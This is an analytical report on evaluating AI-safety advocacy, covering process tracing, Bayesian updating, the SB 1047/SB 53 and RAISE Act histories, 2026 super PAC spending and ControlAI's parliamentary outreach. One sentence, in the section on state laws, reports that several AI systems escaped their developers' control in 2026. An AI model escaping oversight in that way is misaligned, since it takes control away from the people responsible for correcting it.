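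A straw-in-the-wind test changes the evaluator's confidence only slightly, whatever the result. For example, the evaluator might check whether the committee's chair spoke at the group's annual conference. The chair is a little more likely to have spoken there if the group had influence, but chairs speak at many conferences.

Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does little to confirm it. If a draft from before the group's first contact with the committee already contains the clause, the briefing can't have put it there. If the clause appears only in later drafts, the briefing may be the cause, but so may other events in those weeks.

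Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the hypothesis that a group influenced a policy, but failing it proves little. For example, if emails show that a drafter asked the group for a clause on accidents and pasted the reply into the bill, that would be hard to explain if the group had made no difference. But many drafters work from phone calls, so the group could have influenced the bill even if no such emails exist.

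A doubly decisive test confirms a hypothesis that passes and eliminates one that fails. A complete and reliable record of who proposed each amendment, and why the committee accepted it, would come close to providing such a test. These records are rare, so evaluators usually must combine tests. They use hoop tests to eliminate rival explanations and other evidence to support the one that remains.

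The same evidence can fall into a different category if the circumstances change. Suppose the group had published its clause a year before it contacted the committee. An early draft containing the clause would no longer rule out the group's influence, because the drafter could have read the publication. It would still count against the briefing being the source.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns these comparisons into a probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the group changed the clause and E the evidence:

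P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 0.3 that the group changed the clause, and then finds the group's wording in the bill. If the group did change the clause, the chance of finding its wording is 0.4, because drafters often rewrite text in their own style. If it did not, the chance is 0.05, because a drafter could have hit on the same phrase independently. The new probability is:

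0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155, or about 0.77

If the wording had not appeared, the probability would have fallen only to about 0.21. The wording therefore works as a smoking-gun test, though not a very strong one.

If three other groups had circulated the same wording, it could have reached the bill through any of them, so finding it there would be much less surprising if this group had no effect. If the probability of finding it in that case rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability that this group had an effect falls from 0.77 to 0.46. If the first probability rises to 0.4, the wording is equally likely whether or not the group had an effect, and the probability of an effect stays at the initial 0.3. An evaluator who compared the bill only with this group's memo would still report 0.77.

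The groups' claims don't exclude one another, either. A 2019 addendum to Collier (2011), an article on process tracing, points out that rival explanations can sometimes be true together. The committee may have taken the wording seriously because four groups sent it. Each group could then have a high probability of having contributed, and the four probabilities could add up to more than one because they aren't shares of the credit.

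The next table applies the same formula to the four tests, again starting from 0.3. The likelihoods are illustrative.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group changed the clause | Chance if it did not | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chair spoke at the group's conference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | The clause is missing from drafts before first contact | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
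| Smoking gun | An email in which the drafter requests and uses the group's text | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | A complete record that credits the group | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An evaluator can update on each piece of evidence in turn, starting from the previous result. Suppose an aide remembers that the clause came from the group, and that this memory is three times as likely if the group changed the policy as if it didn't. The probability rises from 0.77 to 0.91. But if the aide is only guessing from the familiar wording, her statement adds almost nothing, and the evaluator would be counting the wording twice.

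The starting probability also matters. With the original likelihoods, an evaluator starting at 0.1 would reach 0.47, and one starting at 0.5 would reach 0.89. Neither can look up the correct starting probability. Writing the numbers down lets a critic see which one to dispute, especially if the evaluator chose them before looking at the evidence.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce used a method of this kind to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* says the method's explicit criteria for collecting and weighing evidence can reduce confirmation bias. However, IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* cautions that the method can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Even if the group almost certainly changed the clause, a funder has to estimate separately how large the change was and what it was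 worth.

### Estimating a campaign's value in advance

Contribution analysis and process tracing explain results that have already happened, but a funder has to choose between campaigns before knowing how they will end. The usual estimate is:

expected return = value of the policy × increase in its probability / cost of the campaign

Suppose the funder values the reporting clause at $100 million, and a $500,000 campaign would raise the clause's chance of taking effect from 20% to 25%. The expected return is $100 million × 0.05 / $500,000, or $10 of benefit per dollar.

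Redstone's method, described in *Assessing Advocacy*, is one way to estimate how much a campaign raises a policy's chances. Evaluators take nine conditions, such as strong leadership, allies among decision-makers and a feasible solution, and score each from 1 to 5, both as it is now and as they expect it to be after the campaign. They convert the scores into the chances that the policy will get onto the agenda, become law and take effect in practice, and multiply the three. If those chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the overall chance is 36%. A campaign that raises the chance of becoming law to 0.6 brings the overall chance to about 43%, a gain of 7 percentage points. If the regulator were weak and the chance of proper implementation were only 0.3, the same campaign would add just 2.4 points.

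The Hewlett Foundation used the method to choose where to support clean electricity policies. Based on Redstone's interviews with experts, one state had an estimated 90% chance of adopting a stronger renewable energy requirement if the foundation made its grants. The grants were estimated to contribute 50 percentage points of that, which implies a 40% chance without them. These estimates helped move the state to the top of a list of ten states and one region. If the requirement passed, the result would fit the 90% forecast, but the foundation still wouldn't know whether the 40% estimate had been right.

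The increase in probability is the weakest input. The campaign's budget shows the cost. The value of the policy may be extremely uncertain, but it cancels out when a funder compares two campaigns for the same clause, and experience with similar laws can improve the estimate. The increase in probability is the difference between the clause's chance of passing with the campaign and its chance without it. Only one of those situations ever happens, and the funder sees only whether the clause passed. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, it would take about 1,090 campaigns in each group to reliably distinguish a 25% success rate from a 20% one.

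Small errors in the two chances also become large errors in the difference between them. If each could be wrong by 3 points, the increase from 20% to 25% could be anywhere from -1 to 11 points. The expected return would then be between a loss of $2 and a gain of $22 per dollar. The estimates often come from people who want the campaign to go ahead, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. *Assessing Advocacy* acknowledges that such estimates generally have large margins of error. It recommends them as a starting point for discussion and says they are most useful when the differences between campaigns are striking.

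### How often policies change

Funders can at least compare such estimates with how often policies change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues on which interest groups lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. Researchers had often concentrated on well-known fights or on bills close to a final vote, which made change look more common than it was. To avoid this, Baumgartner's team chose organisations at random from official lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the latest issue they had worked on, then followed those issues for four years.

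Policy had not changed on almost 70% of the issues after two years, and on about 60% after four. When it did change, it more often changed a lot than modestly. Policies also change for reasons other than advocacy, so these figures are not success rates for advocates. If a group had lobbied for change on ten typical issues, it could have expected policy to change on about four of them within four years, even if its own work had no effect. A funder who credited the group with every change would overestimate its influence.

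Money and other resources were weak predictors of who won. For each set of advocates who wanted the same outcome, Baumgartner and colleagues combined ten measures of resources, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and the number of organisations with their own lobbyists. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

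One reason was that well-resourced opponents tended to face each other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Advocates of change had the advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on five. That is hardly better than the rate for all issues, although Baumgartner and colleagues cite it as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win. Defenders of existing policy did better, keeping it in place on six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, but both groups are very small.

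The weak relationship doesn't prove that spending is useless, because two sides that spend similar amounts may cancel each other out, and either might lose by stopping. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) also argues that a small top tier of interest groups can sway policy even though the two sides' combined resources cancel out. If AI companies oppose a clause, a larger campaign by safety groups may prompt them to spend more too, so the clause's chances could rise less than the funder expected.

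Baumgartner and colleagues found that the government's own position mattered more than advocates' resources. With other factors held at typical values, advocates of change had a 24% chance of some success within two years if the president's administration was not defending existing policy, but only 6% if it was. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources relative to opponents raised the chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, there was no significant relationship between resources and success for advocates of change.

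These figures come from one government more than twenty years ago, so they are only a rough guide to AI policy, especially outside the United States. They still give funders reason to question large forecasts. The 15-point increase is associated with a major shift in the resources of everyone on one side of an issue. A $500,000 grant to one group would usually change the balance of resources much less, so anyone who expects it to add 15 points should be able to name a specific reason. For example, the administration may already want an accident reporting rule, and the group may be the only one able to draft a workable clause in time.

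## What has AI safety advocacy been shown to change?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. AI safety groups helped write California's, and such laws are the most concrete results the field's advocates can claim. In 2026, groups that favour AI safety rules spent tens of millions of dollars on US elections, and the campaign group ControlAI collected signatures from more than a hundred British legislators.

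### State laws on frontier AI

A California legislator can list outside groups as official sponsors of a bill, and these groups usually help draft it and win votes. When state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a group founded by young campaigners for AI rules. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down.

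OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 legislators made two changes that Anthropic had asked for. They dropped a proposed new regulator and the attorney general's power to sue a company for careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic afterwards wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

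An evaluator would have recorded a failure that autumn. But Newsom responded to the debate by asking experts for advice on AI rules, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability.

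New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, has a similar history. According to WYSU (2026), it requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

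The public record shows that the sponsors contributed to SB 1047, but their contribution to SB 53 is less certain. Newsom had already asked for expert advice, and he might have signed some kind of transparency law without further lobbying. However, he had sought that advice because of SB 1047. A funder could reasonably credit the sponsors with bringing the subject to his attention, but not with everything he later signed.

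Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it also makes it harder to tell how much credit advocates deserve. Advocates may have persuaded Anthropic, or legislators may have cut the bill's requirements until little remained that Anthropic wasn't already doing. The removal of audits and shutdown rules supports the second explanation, as does Anthropic's statement that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. If that explanation is right, the law mainly affects companies that would otherwise have abandoned those practices, and nobody yet knows how many would have.

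Several AI systems escaped their developers' control in 2026, and the public backlash gave politicians another reason to act. These incidents can't explain SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because governors signed both in 2025. But they could have influenced Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The dates of the bill's drafts would provide a process-tracing hoop test. If legislators settled the text before the incidents became public, the incidents could have influenced the governor's decision to sign but not the wording.

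Sponsors work on many bills at once, so treating a sponsor's whole budget as the cost of one law would overstate that cost. Counting only the state where a group lobbied could understate the benefit, because the California and New York laws have become models for several other states, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. But all these laws would lose much of their value if Congress replaced them with a weaker national rule, and one well-funded group entered the 2026 elections partly to push for such a rule.

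### The money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future, the largest in AI politics, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a network with substantial backing from Anthropic, launched months later to oppose it.

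*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October 2026. Later totals vary with what they include, but in both of the following counts the side that wanted more regulation spent more. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which favours regulation, said it had spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, on the industry side, had spent at least $54 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used federal records of spending for or against particular candidates, and counted only $44.4 million from all the groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from the industry side.

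That side includes two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Gage classes them as populists, who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. The two groups mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them. The table combines NDTV Profit's results for the two large networks with Gage's for the newer groups.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
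| Public First | Backed 17 | 10 won |
| Leading the Future | Backed 48 | 41 won; two races had not been called |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 | All 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 5 in the general election | All 5 lost |

### Would the winners have won anyway?

Leading the Future has a higher success rate than Public First, mostly because it chose safer seats. If it had picked 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning without its help, it could have expected about 41 of them to win even if its support changed no results. Its candidates lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists. In one of them, two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

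The newer groups' perfect record is also weak evidence. Their 11 targets were ten different people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing. The Straits Times' *US midterms* lists several causes of the swing that have little to do with AI, including the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party.

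Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results allow a rough comparison. Gage names four of its Democrats, who all won, and five of its Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Party therefore seems to have mattered far more than Public First's help, though the seats differed and the network may have spent more on some candidates than others. The swing also can't explain Scott Wiener's win in San Francisco, where a Democrat would almost certainly have won in any year. But Wiener was already a prominent state senator, and his win alone can't show how much Public First's money helped.

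Field experiments give a funder a better starting estimate. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left comparable voters alone. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

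The average effect of zero has exceptions. Contact months before an election can change people's preferences, but the effect wears off by election day, according to Mother Jones's summary of the research. One group, Working America, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition would have, according to Kalla and Broockman. There is also less evidence on television advertising, which super PACs buy heavily, than on visits, calls and letters.

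Persuasion fails in general elections partly because candidates carry party labels and most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary, all the candidates usually belong to the same party, so a campaign has more room to influence the choice. The AI groups spent most of their money in primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two large networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The average effect of zero in general elections therefore doesn't settle whether most of this money was wasted.

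Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is one race that the money might have decided. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee, the sitting congresswoman, against a progressive challenger. NDTV Profit calls her victory narrow, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed to primary victory". If the race was close, a small effect on voters could have changed the result. To judge the spending's impact, a funder would also need to know how differently the challenger would have voted on AI.

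### The campaign over Alex Bores

The most expensive test came in June 2026, when Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him because of his part in the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim it had defeated an author of the law, and other politicians could conclude that writing such a law attracts powerful opponents.

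But according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. No AI company had spent heavily to elect him. In a victory speech quoted by Fortune (2026), he told both camps that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Because Bores and Lasher were similar, Public First had much less to gain. Suppose a funder valued electing Bores at $100 million and electing Lasher at $80 million, each compared with electing a member who ignored AI. If the $15 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowered Lasher's by the same amount, the expected gain would be 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million. These numbers are invented, but the two candidates would have to differ a great deal for the change in their chances to justify the spending.

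The attack on Bores may also have helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI rules, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If the attack won Bores support by making him better known, an evaluator who compared his early polls with his final vote would wrongly credit Public First with that support. However, candidates often rise in the polls as voters start paying attention, and Calvin had an interest in describing the attack as a failure.

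### Public opinion and politicians' positions

Many voters were hostile to AI by November. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said it would do society more harm than good. Gage reports that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hashim and Irwin argue that no amount of super PAC money could have overcome voters' desire for regulation.

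Other surveys suggest that AI decided fewer votes than this. AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to a technology industry group's founder cited in The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026). Almost 40% of voters in exit polls named the economy as their main concern. Both sets of results can be accurate, because people who call AI a major factor when asked about it directly may still put several other issues first. The data centre votes are also an uncertain guide to opinion on AI safety. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules.

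Donors to safety campaigns wanted more than to win seats. Several told Curi they feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence. One of them, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he had seen the crypto industry gain outsized influence in 2024 and didn't want a repeat. The outcome to measure would then be what candidates, including those who lost, said and promised about AI.

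Leading the Future supported some politicians who took positions its funders disliked. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who publicly backed state AI rules. It also supported Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Spending by safety advocates may have made such positions less politically risky, but voters' hostility to AI also gave politicians a reason to take them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

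Leading the Future became weaker during the year. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. The protests followed the campaign against Bores, so the timing fits the claim that the attack backfired. Hashim and Irwin add that articles in their own publication, Transformer, reportedly contributed to the backlash. If the protests did lead Brockman to withdraw the donation, employees and reporters cost Leading the Future more money than Public First spent on Bores.

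### Hidden donors and the charge of alarmism

Dossier's *The 'Trust and Safety' Regime Wants Its Power Back*, a partisan newsletter article, calls the AI safety movement "a political project masquerading as a mere request" for safer products, and argues that its organisers want control over speech. The article relies on the past writing of one organiser at Guardrails Alliance, and gives no evidence that campaign spending changed public beliefs. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, makes the narrower claim in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

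Public First's spokesperson said the group was working "to elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards". If the public was already calling for safeguards, the group did not manufacture the alarm, but it also can't take credit for the support for regulation. The incidents of 2026 and local anger over data centres would probably have made many voters uneasy even without a campaign.

The complaint about hidden donors is better supported. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, does not. By April 2026 it had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose $20 million gift could not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors,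 whose names voters couldn't learn. It found this especially odd in a group that demands transparency from AI companies.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs to counteract the industry's spending, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funded a separate non-profit that could hide its own donors. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, which connects it to the field it was criticising.

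Secrecy also makes the spending harder to evaluate, because donors who can't see who else is giving can't judge whether another gift would add to the campaign or replace money that would have come anyway. Anthropic's gift is restricted, but it can similarly replace other donors' money for Public First Action's research and public education, and that money can then go to elections.

Curi reports that some Democrats also criticised Guardrails Alliance, warning that opposing certain Democratic candidates could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI. The only Democrat it opposed in November was Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost.

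### ControlAI and the UK Parliament

ControlAI, whose backers include the investor Jaan Tallinn, tries to persuade legislators one at a time that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It began contacting members of the UK Parliament in December 2024, mostly without introductions. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatures on a statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

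That is about two meetings a week, which a small team could manage. Signatures are an outcome rather than an output, and anyone can check many of the names on the campaign's website. Nobody would have signed the statement without ControlAI's campaign, but the legislators who accepted a meeting may already have been worried about AI. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for technology regulation for years.

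In its impact report, ControlAI (2026) claims larger effects, crediting its work with two House of Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The group also advised on an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported the amendment, according to ControlAI, compared with about 46 who had signed the statement by May. Supporting an amendment is a bigger commitment than signing a general statement, so the number who supported the amendment is a better sign of how many MPs would act in Parliament.

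The campaign has not produced the law it wants. The government's update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The roughly 46 MPs were about 7% of the House of Commons, too few to force a government with a majority to act. Ministers also had reasons to delay. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* mentions one of them, American opposition to strict rules. The campaign may have made it harder for ministers to drop the subject, but showing this would require evidence from inside government.

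Even a new law would not prove that ControlAI had succeeded. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the government to regulate the most powerful AI systems by "delivering on its promise", which Labour made in its 2024 election manifesto, before the campaign began. An evaluator would need to show that ministers had stopped planning a bill and resumed because of the signatories, or that the bill contained provisions from the draft that ControlAI gave to the prime minister's office.

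ControlAI could measure an earlier step much more precisely. It approaches hundreds of legislators, so it could randomly choose whom to invite first, then compare what share of each group raised the dangers of AI in Parliament before the second group was invited. Detecting an increase from 5% to 15% would require about 140 legislators in each group, according to the formula used earlier for training programmes. Legislators talk to one another, which would make the effect of the invitations look smaller than it was. The experiment couldn't show whether speeches lead to laws, but it would separate ControlAI's effect from the interest legislators already had.

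### What one more result costs

SB 53 is a fairly good example of raising impact without growth, because its sponsors did not need more staff for each company it covered, and legislators elsewhere could copy it at their own expense.

Election spending is much more like a training programme, in that supporting more candidates takes more money. Public First's $63 million comes to about $3.7 million for each of its 17 congressional candidates, although the total may include other costs and the Bores race raises the average. Its co-founder Brad Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman. At the same average, that would have cost $185 million to $222 million. Public First had already spent about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all applicants in its main 2026 round.

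ControlAI needs more staff time as it holds more meetings. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and it has to build relationships from scratch in each new country. Its impact will grow faster than its staff time only if enough of those lawmakers pass a rule.

How much safety advocacy costs also depends on its opponents. A safety group usually needs 60 Senate votes to pass a federal law, so an opponent can block it by holding 41. Leading the Future finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent and promised "a multi-cycle effort", so Public First may have to raise similar sums for 2028 to keep matching it.

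## What do networks, events and media add?

Some AI safety groups try to raise their impact by changing how the rest of the field works or what the public thinks about AI, rather than by lobbying policymakers or donating to campaigns. They introduce researchers to one another, help organisations plan together, and spread ideas and software. Former staff of some groups also go on to found new organisations. Evaluators can look for evidence of each of these effects.

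| Way of raising impact | Trace it leaves | Why the trace can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing people who then work together | Joint papers and projects, jobs found through a contact | They might have met anyway |
| Coordinating groups | Shared plans, pooled funds, a duplicate project that someone drops | A plan may change nobody's work |
| Spreading ideas or tools | Views, citations, downloads, published work that uses the tool | People can watch or download without acting |
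| Staff leaving to found organisations | Founders' earlier jobs, and the new organisation's size and results | The founder might have started it without that job |

### A social event that cost $5,200

The Center for AI Safety used its 2023 model to score both student programmes and events for established researchers in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The events took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

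| Event | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with $75,000 less prize money (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |

A few inputs are enough to reproduce the social's score. According to a reader who examined the published code, the model has an average of about 312 people attending. It assumes that the average relevance of their research then rises from about 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale where adversarial robustness counts as 1. Many of them are professors, whom the model values at ten research scientists each, so the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists. Over the model's 60 years, this gives:

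312 × 0.051 × 2.2 × 60 = about 2,100 QARYs

The 20% annual discount, together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI research, reduces this by a factor of 14, to 150.

The increase in relevance is the weakest of these inputs. It is equivalent to one or two average attendees permanently leaving irrelevant research for a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That is a lot to expect from a social, especially as the Center counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as an attendee. This estimate, like most of the model's inputs, reflects practitioners' opinions. The Center recommended that future assessments compare participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group.

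Even if the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the social would score 290, about twice the university group's score of 140 in the same model. A score of 290 requires only that about one such social in 60 completely win over one average attendee. The social was therefore probably worth its $5,200, although nobody knows its effect to within a factor of 100.

Cheap events produce extreme ratios because cost is the denominator. Suppose the organisers of both events had left $5,000 of unpaid work out of their costs. Including it would halve the social's score, to about 14,700, but lower the workshop's only from 3,300 to about 3,100.

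The social also cost only about $15 per person because researchers had already travelled to the conference for other reasons. Gathering the same professors in an ordinary week would cost more. $1 million would pay for 192 such socials, but NeurIPS takes place once a year, and a second social that week would mostly attract people who had been to the first. The Center wrote that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

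The workshop's returns also fall as its budget grows. In the model, a $35,000 version produces 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per $1 million. Adding $75,000 in prize money produces only 110 more, or about 1,500 per $1 million. The Center based the relationship between budget and attendance partly on intuition, so the exact fall is uncertain, but a funder who relied on the average of 3,300 per $1 million would expect too much from a larger prize.

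### Surveys of conference attendees

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, a series of conferences where AI safety is one of several causes. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* counts more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, who reported over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or between eight and nine each. They rated the conferences five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. These figures don't measure whether the connections led to any further results.

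In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, CEA compares five regional conferences, with 3,568 attendees, to seven retreats, with 129, all held in late 2022. About 500 people answered a survey three to eight months after the events. In the survey, a connection meant someone the respondent had met at the event and would now feel comfortable asking for a favour.

| Measure | Conferences | Retreats |
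|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 |
| New connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Connections that might speed up the person's path to impact | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per connection, adjusted | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per "impact point", adjusted | $1,219 | $1,711 |

The adjusted figures exclude events that would have happened without CEA's support. The head of the programme used organisers' answers to estimate that 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have existed anyway. Both estimates are probably too low, because some organisers who said they had no other possible funder probably had one.

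The impact points were an attempt to measure what followed from an event. The head of the programme read every written answer and gave 50 points for starting a project, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, 10 for moving to a priority cause, 5 for finding a future collaborator, and 1 for taking an opportunity more seriously. The more likely the attendee thought the same result would have been without the event, the fewer points it received.

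On this evidence, some connections led to work that would not otherwise have happened. One attendee said that without the Singapore conference they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to MATS, which later accepted them. But the three highest-scoring stories from each event accounted for 20–55% of its points, so the result depends largely on a few people's guesses about their own lives. The scale exaggerates this concentration because it counts one new project as much as 50 inspiring conversations. CEA could check the highest-scoring stories by asking the employer or grantmaker involved whether the meeting mattered.

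A study of an Australian conference in the same series did use a comparison group. It surveyed attendees and non-attendees before the conference and about six months later, and found no significant lasting effect on attendees' behaviour or attitudes. But with only about 40 people in each group, it had roughly a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. The attendees were also more involved in the movement than the non-attendees before the conference.

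A member of CEA's events team replied that much of a conference's value probably comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, and that such a survey would miss them. This objection is fair, because if one attendee in 100 starts something important, a sample of 40 has a two-in-three chance of including nobody who did. But it also means CEA can't use high average satisfaction as evidence that its conferences work.

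### Coordinating groups

According to CEA's comparison, retreats are still likely to be better than conferences for getting organisations to agree on something, but counting connections is a poor way to evaluate such retreats.

A changed decision is better evidence of impact. Suppose three training groups meet at a retreat and discover that they are all planning a course for the same students, so one of them designs a course for government staff instead. The retreat's benefit is how much more valuable that course is than the duplicate would have been, minus the cost of the retreat. The group's plans from before the retreat would provide a process-tracing hoop test, because the retreat can't have caused the switch if the group had already planned it.

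Long campaigns are much harder to evaluate. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the Civil Marriage Collaborative, a group of eight American funders that had pooled grants for same-sex marriage campaigns since 2004. It gave $1.62 million in 2013, and by then most Americans supported same-sex marriage. But the change in opinion had many causes, and the funders might have supported the same campaigns separately. To find out what pooling added, an evaluator would have to identify groups that no single funder would have supported, or work that the funders would have paid for twice.

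If a body coordinates groups in 20 cities, an evaluator can also check whether results improved most where the groups coordinated best. This is stronger evidence than one success story, but groups that already trust each other may coordinate more easily and achieve more anyway. So the evaluator would need to know how well each city's groups were doing beforehand, and trace how particular joint decisions led to the results.

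### Minutes of video per dollar

Videos can reach people who would never attend an AI safety event. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared what different channels achieve for their money, using this measure:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

They divided the result by each channel's cost minus its revenue. They counted unpaid work as a cost, because creators could have spent the time on something else.

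The last three factors are the quality weights. A random person from anywhere in the world has an audience weight of 1, and more influential viewers have higher weights. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, relative to a minute from Robert Miles, a long-established maker of AI safety videos. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the rater wants the message to spread.

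Suppose 100,000 people watch a third of a 20-minute video that cost $10,000. That is about 667,000 minutes of viewing, or 67 per dollar. Multiplying by weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment gives a score of 100 per dollar. Someone who gave the audience a weight of 12 would score the same video at 300 per dollar.

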